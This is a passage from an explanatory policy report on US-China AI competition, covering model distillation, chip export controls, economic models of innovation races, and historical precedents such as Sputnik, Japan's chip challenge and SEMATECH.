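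Anthropic's figure is small compared with the amount of text used in pretraining. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would amount to 400 billion tokens, whereas developers often pretrain on more than 10 trillion. Distilled answers therefore cannot replace pretraining, but they can matter a great deal in later training, which needs much less data if the data is good. Chan similarly expects defences against distillation to slow minor releases soon, and limits on compute to slow the big pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

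American developers try to prevent copying by looking for suspicious patterns of use, blocking the accounts responsible and hiding their models' full reasoning. Reuters' sources say these defences slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, but one source said Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta. Protecting one developer's model therefore does little to preserve the American lead if another American developer's equally good model is easier to copy.

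If the Chinese lag grows from between three and six months to the projected nine, distillation and foreign compute together will have saved Chinese developers roughly three to six months. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of the two. Distillation probably explains a substantial part of Chinese models' strength in programming and agent tasks, but much less of their underlying ability. Even a perfect defence against distillation would leave China with capable developers who have trained their own base models.

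### How China has responded

China's most important response has been to refuse American chips that it could have bought. Keeping H200s out leaves Chinese developers with less compute now, but it guarantees customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. The Chinese government has in effect accepted less access to advanced chips in exchange for faster innovation at home.

China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. In September 2025 BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. After trade talks, both governments suspended these measures for a year. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes the American suspension.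 The episode showed that China can pressure the United States into suspending some of its controls.

In October 2026 China also published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, so it now wants to protect its own AI as well as acquire AI from other countries. After the American rule in November, China's commerce ministry promised further countermeasures but didn't name them.

### Should Nvidia sell to China?

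Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* explains that sales there give Huawei the money to improve its chips and eventually compete abroad. If Chinese developers used Nvidia chips instead, they would keep writing software for an American system. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, defended the H200 sales with a similar argument in January, saying they would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

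*China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, goes further and calls the controls counterproductive. Its main example is that Z.ai's GLM-4.5 ran on only eight H20 chips. But running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, and the H20 is itself an American chip, designed by Nvidia. The example shows that Chinese developers are efficient, but it doesn't show that they can do without Nvidia.

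China's response to the H200 also weakens Huang's argument. The United States licensed hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but China kept most of the H200s out to protect its own industry, so Huawei's home market was protected even when Washington was willing to sell. Huang could reply that China might have accepted better chips, or that the earlier bans taught it to distrust American suppliers. Both are plausible, but selling now would not easily undo that distrust, because no Chinese company could be sure that the next president would keep allowing sales.

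Nvidia's commercial case for selling to China is weak while chips are scarce. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that because of the backlog of orders for its newest chips, the November rule would not reduce the company's revenue. A chip not sold to China will probably go to another customer soon, quite possibly an American AI developer. The case for selling would be stronger if supply caught up with demand.

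Opponents of sales also worry about who the buyers are. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the licences for national security. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received approvals while on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

Congress now seems likely to side with the opponents of chip sales to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that three bills are due to go into the annual defence act. They had not become law by early December 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their processors are, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's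 access to AI chips*.

The third bill, the Match Act, addresses the long-term risk that Huang describes. It would press allies to restrict what companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to China, and have the United States impose controls itself if negotiations failed. Huawei can benefit fully from a protected market only if Chinese factories can make enough chips to supply it, and they still need foreign machines to do that. Lawmakers have softened the bill so that foreign companies could continue to service restricted machines already in China if they got American permission. Those machines will help determine how many AI chips China can make in the next few years.

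## Does rivalry make innovation faster?

Rivalry usually speeds up innovation when competitors are closely matched, try different approaches and can each get the equipment they need. The gain shrinks if they duplicate each other's work or bid for the same chips, and a competitor that falls far behind may give up. Two well-known studies of Chinese imports reached opposite conclusions, and the one with stronger evidence found that import competition reduced innovation in the United States. But this research is about companies, and governments can have additional reasons to keep competing.

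### Why rivals spend more than they would alone

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled several identical firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and spending more gives it a better chance of succeeding in any given period. The first to succeed gets the whole prize. As more firms join, each spends less because its chance of winning falls. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds in any given period still rises, so the invention comes sooner on average.

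Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption so that firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. Each firm then spends more when it has more rivals. A firm with rivals may lose the prize altogether if it goes slowly, whereas a firm working alone would only get it later.

AI developers face both kinds of cost. They commit money to data centres years in advance, but they pay salaries and rent compute month by month. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether one more rival makes each developer spend more, although in both models the first success comes sooner.

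In both models, the firms together spend more than would be best for society. This is because part of what a firm gains by hurrying is a prize that another firm would otherwise have won, and no one else benefits from that change of winner.

### What a second developer adds

Suppose one developer has a success rate of 20% a year, spread evenly over time. Its expected wait is 1 divided by 0.2, or 5 years. If two developers work independently, their success rates λ₁ and λ₂ add up:

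expected wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂)

Two developers with rates of 20% can expect the first success after 2.5 years. If rivalry makes both work harder and raises each rate to 30%, the wait falls to about 1.7 years. (With a single chance at the end of each year, the three waits would be 5, 2.8 and 2.0 years.)

Under simple assumptions, Lee and Wilde's model implies an increase from 20% to about 30%. If costs rise with the square of the success rate and developers discount future money by 10% a year, a developer that would choose a 20% success rate alone chooses about 29% when it has an equal rival. But at 30%, each developer spends 2.25 times as much per year as it would at 20%. Together, the two spend 4.5 times as much per year as the lone developer but for a third as long, so the invention costs 50% more in total.

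The time saved is smaller if both follow the same approach. Let s be the share of each developer's chances that comes from advances both would make at the same moment. With equal success rates λ, the combined rate is

combined rate = (2 − s) × λ

| Situation | Combined rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| One developer at 20% | 20% | 5 years |
| Two independent developers at 20% | 40% | 2.5 years |
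| Two independent developers at 30% | 60% | 1.7 years |
| Two at 30%, half of their chances shared | 45% | 2.2 years |
| Two at 30%, all of their chances shared | 30% | 3.3 years |
| Two that split the chips one would have had | 20% | 5 years |

If two developers would succeed or fail at the same things, the second speeds up innovation only by putting pressure on the first. American and Chinese developers train broadly similar models in similar ways, so much of their work probably overlaps.

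The last row assumes that success is proportional to compute and that the supply of chips is fixed. Each developer then gets half the chips and succeeds 10% of the time. When they bid against each other, they only raise the price, much as happened in the memory shortage of 2026. High prices eventually pay for new factories, but over a year or two, competition between the United States and China affects who gets the chips more than how many there are.

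A rival also adds less if several developers are already competing. If three independent American developers each had a success rate of 20% a year, the first success would take 1.7 years on average. Adding a Chinese developer with the same rate would shorten that by only five months, unless its presence made the other three work harder.

### When a laggard gives up

In some models of patent races, past research doesn't improve a firm's chances today, so no firm can be ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, instead assumes that experience raises a firm's chance of success. Suppose the prize is big enough to pay for one research programme but not for two. If one firm starts slightly earlier and the other can never catch up in experience, the second firm drops out immediately, which ends the competition. The second firm could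 still win by luck, but it can foresee that the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile.

The follower has more reason to keep competing if it can leapfrog the leader. Leapfrogging can happen when research has several stages, because a firm that is behind may still finish a stage first. It can also happen when the leader learns of the follower's progress too late to respond.

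*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added chance to the race and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. If the later result holds for AI, American export controls could slow progress at the frontier both by denying Chinese developers compute and by making American developers feel safer in their lead.

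The evidence for this pattern is mixed. *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory experiment that tested the 1987 model, found that tied players did invest more near the end of the race. But leaders didn't invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the size of the gap mostly didn't affect investment the way the model predicted. A follower may also take bigger risks when it falls behind. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), it tries long shots before giving up. An AI developer in that position might bet on an unusual method instead of training a smaller version of the leader's model.

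Being behind does not seem to have discouraged Chinese AI developers. Moonshot and Z.ai, for example, kept working on larger models even as they lost access to foreign compute. One reason is that a slightly weaker model can still win customers if it is cheap. New methods also give followers occasional chances to overtake the leaders, although no Chinese developer has yet taken the overall lead.

The dominance doctrine described earlier is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivalry keeps speeding AI up. If AI systems did most AI research and even a small lead kept growing, a follower could not expect to overtake the leader. A profit-seeking follower would then have little reason to keep competing, and the leader would have less reason to hurry.

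### Level competitors and laggards

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the encouraging and discouraging effects of competition in one model. A firm decides how much to innovate by comparing its current profit with the profit it would earn after innovating. When two firms have equally good technology, fierce competition leaves both with almost no profit, so each has a strong incentive to get ahead. A firm that is behind already earns little, and fierce competition lowers the profit it could expect after catching up, so it tries less hard.

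More competition therefore speeds up innovation when two firms are level and slows it down in laggards. Under intense competition, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other takes a long time to catch up, so the industry spends most of its time with a discouraged laggard. Innovation can thus rise with competition up to a point and then fall, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often they were cited, and competition by how low profit margins were. Because innovation also affects profits, they checked the result using changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market. The peak lay near the middle of the data, so typical industries were close to the level of competition most favourable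 to innovation. In industries where firms were closer together technologically, innovation was higher and the curve was steeper.

Competition between American and Chinese AI developers falls between the two cases. A lag of six or seven months is short enough for a Chinese developer to hope to catch up, but American models are much better at the hardest tasks. The best American developers are closer to one another than to any Chinese company, so much of their incentive to escape competition may come from other American firms. Several Chinese developers also have models of similar strength, which gives them the same incentive to get ahead of one another. The economic model is also much simpler than the AI industry. It has only two firms per industry, no new entrants and a leader that gains nothing by moving further ahead.

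### What changes when the follower can copy

Aghion and colleagues allow a laggard to catch up by copying, at a rate h, even if it spends nothing on research. If π is the leader's profit and Δ measures how intense competition is, each of two level firms chooses a success rate of

n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

Suppose a leader's profit is 8% of the industry's sales (π = 0.08) and competition is as intense as possible (Δ = 1), so level firms make no profit. Without copying, each level firm chooses a success rate of √0.16, or 40%. If a laggard can copy at a rate of 30% a year, each chooses √0.25 − 0.3, or 20%. Easy copying halves the rate they choose because a firm that gets ahead can't expect to stay there for long.

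But copying also brings the two firms level again sooner. The table applies the full model to the same example. Advances at the frontier include only those that firms make when they are level, so a laggard's catching up doesn't count.

| Copying rate per year | Success rate each level firm chooses | Share of time the firms are level | Frontier advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 17% | 0.14 |
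| 30% | 20% | 46% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 8% | 87% | 0.13 |

In this example, moderate copying makes the frontier advance faster, but very easy copying slows it down again. The exact numbers mean little for AI, but the two opposing effects are real. Distillation and open-weight models make it less profitable to develop an expensive new model, but they also keep more competitors close enough to threaten the leader. Better defences against distillation would therefore increase the reward for getting ahead but could leave the leader under less pressure afterwards.

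The benefit of copying shown in the table depends heavily on assuming that the leader stops innovating until the other firm catches up. In practice, AI leaders keep releasing better models while they are ahead, so copying may do less to speed up progress at the frontier than it does in the example. Copying still speeds up adoption, because cheap copies let more people use capable models whatever happens at the frontier.

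### What Chinese imports did to innovation

The rise of Chinese manufacturing after 1990 let economists test how companies respond to Chinese competition. *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2015) studied firms in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, the industry's firms took out 3.2% more patents. They also used more computers per worker and became more productive. Imports from rich countries had no significant effect.

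Chinese imports might have grown fastest where European firms were already weak, or patents might have risen for an unrelated reason. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues studied clothing and textiles, where Europe removed its quotas on Chinese goods after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Imports grew most in the products that had faced the tightest quotas. Using only the import growth linked to the quotas, they estimated an effect on patents almost six times as large as their estimate for all industries.

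One explanation is that engineers and skilled workers were "trapped" in making old products. Once Chinese goods made those products unprofitable, a firm could move the same people to new ones at little extra cost.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues found the opposite in the United States in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020). They matched patents to publicly traded American companies and compared industries with more and less exposure to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. When Chinese imports grew by one percentage point relative to an industry's home market, its firms' patents fell by about 1.4% and their research spending by about 1%. The average firm's exposure grew by 6.5 points between 1999 and 2007, which implies roughly 9% fewer patents than it would otherwise have had.

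Autor and colleagues used only the part of the increase in Chinese imports that matched China's growing exports to eight other rich countries, so that problems specific to American industries would not distort the result. They also adjusted for older trends, because computer firms' patenting had been rising since before Chinese imports surged, which hid the negative effect in a simple comparison. The effect remained when they used changes in trade policy instead of exports to other countries. Patents by universities and governments did not fall in the same fields, which suggests that the effect did not simply reflect a shortage of new ideas there.

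#### Can both results be right?

Autor and colleagues suggest that the upside-down U could explain the difference. Gaps between leading and lagging firms are larger in American industries than in European ones, so increased competition may have discouraged more firms in America. In their data, import competition reduced patenting more among firms that were initially less productive or less profitable, but this difference was statistically clear only when they divided firms by capital per worker. They also mention that Europe's trade with China was more balanced, so the shock there may have been milder.

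A simpler explanation is that the European increase in patents was a statistical error. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, found coding mistakes in an important check of that result. They also objected to how Bloom and colleagues treated firms with no patents. Growth calculations often use logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the original study added one to every firm's patent count.

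Adding one to patent counts can create a difference where none exists. Between 2000 and 2005, average patents per firm fell from 0.72 to 0.042 in the textile industries most exposed to China, and from 1.97 to 0.11 in the others. Both fell by 94%, largely because many recent applications were still pending. After adding one, the fall becomes 39% in the exposed industries and 63% in the others, so the exposed firms seem to have done much better. When Campbell and Mau used actual patent counts and corrected the errors, the effect of Chinese competition was insignificant or negative, depending on the adjustments for country and industry.

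Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021), in *A reply to Campbell and Mau*, answered that the criticism concerns only one of their nine results. The others include higher productivity, more use of information technology and a shift of jobs towards more advanced firms. That is a fair defence of the study as a whole, but the disputed result, on patents, bears most directly on invention. The European evidence that competition speeds up adoption is now stronger than the evidence that it speeds up invention.

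A later theoretical paper, Helpman's *Foreign competition and innovation* (2024), shows that stronger foreign competitors can make a large firm innovate more or less, depending on how productive the firm is. The effect on an industry therefore depends on its mix of firms.

The American result doesn't necessarily apply to AI. Import competition shrank the affected companies, which cut research roughly in proportion to the fall in their sales, workforce and investment. American AI companies are growing quickly and can raise money on the promise of future profits. But Chinese competition could still slow frontier AI in a similar way. If cheap Chinese models took enough customers from American developers, those developers would have less money for their next training runs.

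### When the competitors are countries

Governments compete for security as well as profit. A firm that loses a patent race gets nothing, but a country that loses a technology race could end up worse off than if nobody had made the invention. It can't avoid that loss by dropping out, because its rival would still win. A country that is behind may therefore keep spending long after a company would have stopped.

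In the earlier example from Lee and Wilde's model, two equal competitors each chose a success rate of about 29%. If each side would be set back by losing as much as it would gain by winning, each chooses about 52%, and the expected wait falls from 1.7 years to just under one. The size of this effect depends on how large the leaders believe the prize and the loss to be. In the 1985 model by Harris and Vickers, how highly each side values the prize also helps determine who wins.

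Fear of losing also makes it more attractive to hold the other side back. A firm gains when its rival slows down because it is more likely to win, but a frightened government also gains safety. It may prefer a policy that slows its rival a lot and itself a little, even if AI advances more slowly overall. Fear can also make competitors less careful, an effect these models leave out.

Governments can keep paying for research that earns no revenue, so foreign competition need not cut their research budgets as it cut those of American manufacturers. But governments can also keep failing programmes alive for political reasons, and secrecy can lead two countries to solve the same problem separately. Extra public money does little to advance frontier AI in the short term if it mostly bids up the price of scarce chips and the salaries of scarce researchers.

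Private investors still pay for most AI development in the United States, so security concerns affect its pace mainly when the government changes what companies can earn, buy or release. There have been too few rivalries between great powers to compare statistically, as economists have done with hundreds of firms, so the evidence on how governments respond to rivalry comes mostly from history.

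## Did the Soviet and Japanese challenges speed up American technology?

The Soviet and Japanese challenges both led the United States to spend more on technology, with mixed results. Americans reached the Moon less than 12 years after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but the space programme seems to have done little for productivity in the rest of the economy. Chipmaking began to advance faster about ten years after Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips, but the speed-up had several causes. An American AI programme of the 1980s, which officials justified partly by pointing to Japan, missed its main goals.

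### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Two months later, the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television. The Soviet rocket worried Americans more than the satellite, because a rocket that can reach orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Many came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, a disparity known as the "missile gap".

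They were wrong. American intelligence agencies had once projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers for such missiles by mid-1961. In September 1961 they estimated that it had 10 to 25, according to the Office of the Historian's copy of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with correcting the mistake.

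The 1961 estimate also explains how the mistake could happen. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was powerful and reliable but too bulky to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet leaders built only a few while they developed a smaller one. Soviet space launches used essentially the same booster. The Soviet Union was ahead in launching heavy objects into space, but that was poor evidence of how many missiles it had ready to fire.

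The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed with the new estimate and thought there were about 50 launchers, partly because he took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a large missile force.

### The American response to Sputnik

In 1958 Congress established NASA, the civilian space agency, and the Eisenhower administration created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to work on military uses of space. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes both as attempts to regain technological leadership. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a draft study of the space race, reports that NASA's budget grew from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4% of federal spending. NASA's contractors employed about 377,000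 people in 1965, up from about 30,000 in 1960.

Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, which provided student loans, fellowships, and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages, according to *National Defense Education Act of 1958*. But the idea was older than Sputnik. Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) notes that school reform had been under discussion for most of a decade. Carl Elliott, who helped write the bill, had entered Congress in the late 1940s aiming to create scholarships, according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center recounts that after Sputnik a Senate committee clerk suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances. Sputnik probably brought forward a law that its supporters already wanted.

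Federal research spending was also rising before Sputnik. The table uses figures from *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) by NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistics office.

| Year | Federally funded research, share of GDP | Business-funded research, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.82% | 0.59% |
| 1957 | 1.31% | 0.73% |
| 1960 | 1.64% | 0.83% |
| 1964 | 1.86% | 0.86% |
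| 2022 | 0.63% | 2.59% |

Almost half of the increase in the federal share between 1955 and 1964 had come by 1957, and the Soviet Union did not launch Sputnik until October of that year. Judging by these figures, Sputnik prolonged a boom in federal research that had already begun.

The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* seem to show a larger response, with federal research spending growing fivefold between 1957 and 1964. But they also show defence research more than doubling in 1959 alone. That jump looks like a change in what officials counted as research, because the NCSES figures rise only slightly that year. The clearest change after Sputnik was in research outside defence, which grew from $0.6 billion in 1957 to $5.9 billion in 1964, mostly because of NASA.

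### What did the Moon programme do for the economy?

NASA hired the companies that were best able to help it, and those companies might have grown quickly anyway. A simple comparison of places with and without NASA contracts would therefore exaggerate what the programme achieved.

Kantor and Whalley got around this problem by using Soviet technology. They took declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme and used software to compare their wording with American patents from before 1958. This identified which industries in which counties already worked on the kind of technology that spaceflight needs, whether or not NASA later chose them. The data cover 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. The comparison is roughly

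effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

S₁ is the growth of space industries (mainly aircraft and electronics) in places with a lot of relevant earlier research, and S₀ is their growth in places with little. O₁ and O₀ are the same figures for other industries. If space industries grew by 60% in the first group of places and 20% in the second, while other industries grew by 15% and 10%, the estimated effect would be (60 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 35 percentage points. Subtracting the second difference removes any general advantage that research-intensive places had.

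In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with the two economists, Kantor said the space industries grew 35% to 50% relative to the comparison group. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. Firms hired more workers and produced more, but there was little evidence that they became more productive, even by 1992. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

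The 30-cent figure is less certain than the lack of spillovers. The 2023 draft put the effect at $1.60 per dollar, close to its estimates for ordinary government spending. The published version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) concluded that the programme had only modest economic effects. Neither version found that new technology spread to other local firms.

The study could still have missed some benefits. It leaves out university research, NASA's own laboratories and everything outside manufacturing. Comparing counties also can't detect the benefits of an invention that helps every county equally. For example, the space programme contributed to integrated circuits and digital communications, which firms across the country eventually used.

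Other economists have estimated much larger returns on public science. According to the think tank ITIF (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that federal research outside defence earns society a return of 140% to 210%. Their estimate covers many kinds of research, including basic science, whereas Kantor argues that the Moon programme mainly combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas." Both findings could be right if basic research spreads through the economy more easily than spacecraft engineering does.

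The Soviet challenge clearly sped up spaceflight. It also led inventors in space industries to move to places well suited to NASA's work. There is much less evidence that it sped up American technology as a whole. ARPA may have done more for technology broadly than NASA did. AIWS, an AI policy initiative, lists computer networking and graphical user interfaces among the technologies that grew out of ARPA's funding. But most of that work came years later and had little to do with catching up in space.

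### Japan's lead in chips and its plans for AI

In the late 1970s the Japanese government and the country's chipmakers ran a series of joint research projects on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology of putting huge numbers of transistors on one chip. According to *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009), most observers believed these projects had greatly improved Japanese chipmaking. In the early 1980s Japanese companies rapidly gained market share and took the lead in memory chips. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 1987 that the decline of American chipmakers was a matter of national security.

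Japan posed a real threat to American chip companies, which were losing customers to Japanese ones, but it posed no real threat in AI. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge. *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West*, an online history, puts the project's cost at more than 57 billion yen and reports that it failed to reach its goals by 1992. By then Britain had responded with a research programme called Alvey, and the European Community with one called ESPRIT.

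### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of about $1 billion. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme paid for new chips and computer designs, as well as a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

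Japan was only part of the reason for the programme. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a Times Higher Education review of a history of the programme, notes that supporters used Japan's Fifth Generation project to justify the large budget. But Gizmodo reports that many of the people involved considered the Soviet military threat more important.

Military demands also shaped the work. The Good Science Project describes the three projects as DARPA's way of serving its military customers when Washington expected the agency to justify its spending. In their history *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) titled part of the chapter on the robotic vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". An engineer who has to show a moving vehicle by a fixed date has good reason to make it work on one road, even if a slower approach would teach researchers more.

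The programme met some specific targets but not its overall goal of machine intelligence. It ended when the government folded it into a broader initiative on high-performance computing and dropped the emphasis on AI. Rivalry had brought more money into AI, but the programme spent much of its AI money on expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Today's best models descend instead from neural networks, which learn from examples and were not the main focus of either the Japanese or the American programme.

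### SEMATECH

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers, including Intel and IBM, founded SEMATECH, a joint research organisation modelled partly on Japan's VLSI projects. The Pentagon paid about half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. SEMATECH tested and improved manufacturing equipment, but didn't design or sell chips. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies. Foreign-owned firms could not join, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away NEC and an American subsidiary of Hitachi.

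Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two ideas about how SEMATECH might affect its members' research spending. Members should spend more if SEMATECH committed them to research they would otherwise have left to competitors, but they could spend less if it let them share results instead of repeating the same work. For example, fourteen companies that each spend $10 million testing the same machine spend $140 million in total, while one joint test could give them all the same information for $10 million.

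The study compared SEMATECH members with other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms, changes across the industry and the age of each company. Membership reduced research spending by about 1.4% of sales. Members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so they spent about $300 million less on research that year than they otherwise would have. This lowered the sample's total research spending by 9%. Members' research spending had still risen as a share of sales since SEMATECH began, but by less than Irwin and Klenow would have expected from the other companies.

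Irwin and Klenow interpret the cut in spending as a sign that companies were getting the same knowledge for less money, so it does not necessarily mean slower progress. Their productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether members also improved faster.

*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) found substantial reporting errors in the earlier study and repeated the analysis with more companies and years. The results varied widely with the method, but on the whole they still suggested that members spent somewhat less. Flamm and Wang put more weight on the fact that members kept paying for SEMATECH themselves after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and contributed more than before. Members evidently found SEMATECH useful, but that does not establish whether the subsidy was necessary.

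### Did SEMATECH make chips improve faster?

The best evidence that the response to Japan sped up a whole technology comes from the 1990s. Chipmakers had introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years, and in 1992 SEMATECH set out to shorten that to two. It brought chipmakers and their suppliers together to draw up a roadmap of the equipment and materials each generation would need, when each had to be ready, and which could delay all the others if missing.

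The first official roadmap, in 1994, still assumed three years, but the next generation arrived a year early. The 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year cycle. If each generation doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area, the increase over ten years is

2^(10/3) ≈ 10 times at the old pace

2^(10/2) = 32 times at the new pace

Prices fell faster too. Flamm calculates that the price of microprocessors of a given quality fell by 40% a year between 1991 and 1995 and by 62% a year between 1995 and 1999. The annual fall in DRAM prices went from 8% to 53%, although a glut of memory chips after 1995 probably explains part of that.

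SEMATECH does not deserve all the credit for the speed-up. Flamm, a former Pentagon official who helped shape the policy of opening the organisation to foreign companies, acknowledges that competition was intensifying around the world at the same time. The speed-up is also hard to attribute to fear of Japan, because by the late 1990s American companies had recovered, the subsidy had ended and SEMATECH was working with foreign chipmakers. The threat from Japan helped create SEMATECH, but the faster cycle came from both international cooperation and competition between companies.

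### Why did American chipmakers recover?

American chipmakers became more profitable from 1988, only a year after SEMATECH began. New manufacturing methods usually take longer than that to raise profits. Irwin and Klenow suggest that a weaker dollar, the 1986 trade agreement with Japan and the growing importance of microprocessors may explain most of the recovery.

The weaker dollar made American chips cheaper abroad and Japanese chips more expensive in the United States. In the trade agreement, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost and to open its market to foreign chips. This gave American chipmakers some relief, but it also made memory more expensive for American computer makers.

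Higher memory prices also helped South Korean companies enter the market, and Samsung was the largest DRAM maker by the early 1990s. Korean competition reduced Japan's share of the world chip market without any improvement in American technology, so comparing the United States only with Japan makes the American recovery look more impressive.

Microprocessors were probably the most important of these causes in the long run. Intel left the DRAM business in 1985, two years before SEMATECH was founded, and concentrated on processors for personal computers. Microprocessors grew from 29% of American chip shipments in 1995 to 46% in 2004, when DRAM made up about 11%. Japanese competition may have helped by making memory unprofitable and pushing Intel's engineers towards a better product, much as Chinese imports may have done for the "trapped" engineers in Bloom and colleagues' study. But the personal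 computer was already creating demand for processors, so American companies would have had good reason to improve them even without Japanese competition.

### How AI differs

Private money pays for most AI development. In 1964 the federal government funded 67% of American research and business funded 31%, according to NCSES. By 2022 the federal share had fallen to 18% and the business share had risen to 75%. Private investors put $286 billion into American AI companies in 2025, compared with the roughly $160 billion the federal government spent on all research in 2022. That investment was about 0.9% of GDP, compared with a little over 0.7% for NASA at its peak.

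The United States probably would not have paid for a Moon landing in the 1960s without Soviet competition, but investors have commercial reasons to fund AI even without competition from China. Foreign competition therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of spending on AI than it did of spending on space. AI also has no equivalent of the Moon landing, after which the government could declare success and spend less. NASA's spending peaked in the mid-1960s and fell by more than half over the next ten years, whereas AI companies can earn money from each better model.

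Chinese developers also affect American ones more directly than the Soviet Union affected NASA. The Soviet Union didn't sell rockets to Americans or share its designs, so its influence came almost entirely through politics. Japanese chipmakers took American customers but tried to keep their production methods secret. Chinese AI companies sell competing products and publish the parameters of many of their models, so American companies can both lose customers to them and learn from them.

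Governments are also less likely to make another error on the scale of the missile gap, because anyone can test published models. They could still be badly wrong about models that companies keep private, or about how many chips a country has.

The benefits of AI may spread more widely than those of the Moon programme. Whalley pointed out in the interview that firms need time to learn to use a general-purpose technology such as AI or computing, so its later effects may be larger than its early ones. He and Kantor looked for such delayed benefits from the space race and didn't find them, but lunar landers have far fewer other uses than language models.

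The chip industry of the 1990s is a closer precedent for AI, because private companies were developing a technology that many other industries could use. Flamm writes that people in the industry repeatedly called for slowing the two-year cycle of new chip generations, to give companies more time to recover the enormous cost of each one. The cycle continued anyway, because any company that slowed down alone risked losing to a competitor that did not.

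## How has fear of losing to China changed American AI policy?

American officials have used competition with China to justify repealing AI rules, speeding up permits for data centres and paying for the use of AI in science. By late 2026 these policies had given federal agencies and some researchers easier access to AI, but there was no good evidence that they had made frontier models improve faster. The rivalry has also led the government to restrict foreign researchers and investment, and these restrictions can slow American research.

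### The AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) lists 103 recommendations for winning what the administration calls "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Most are tasks for federal agencies, such as finding rules that hinder AI, limiting AI funding for states with burdensome regulations, and giving government staff access to frontier models.

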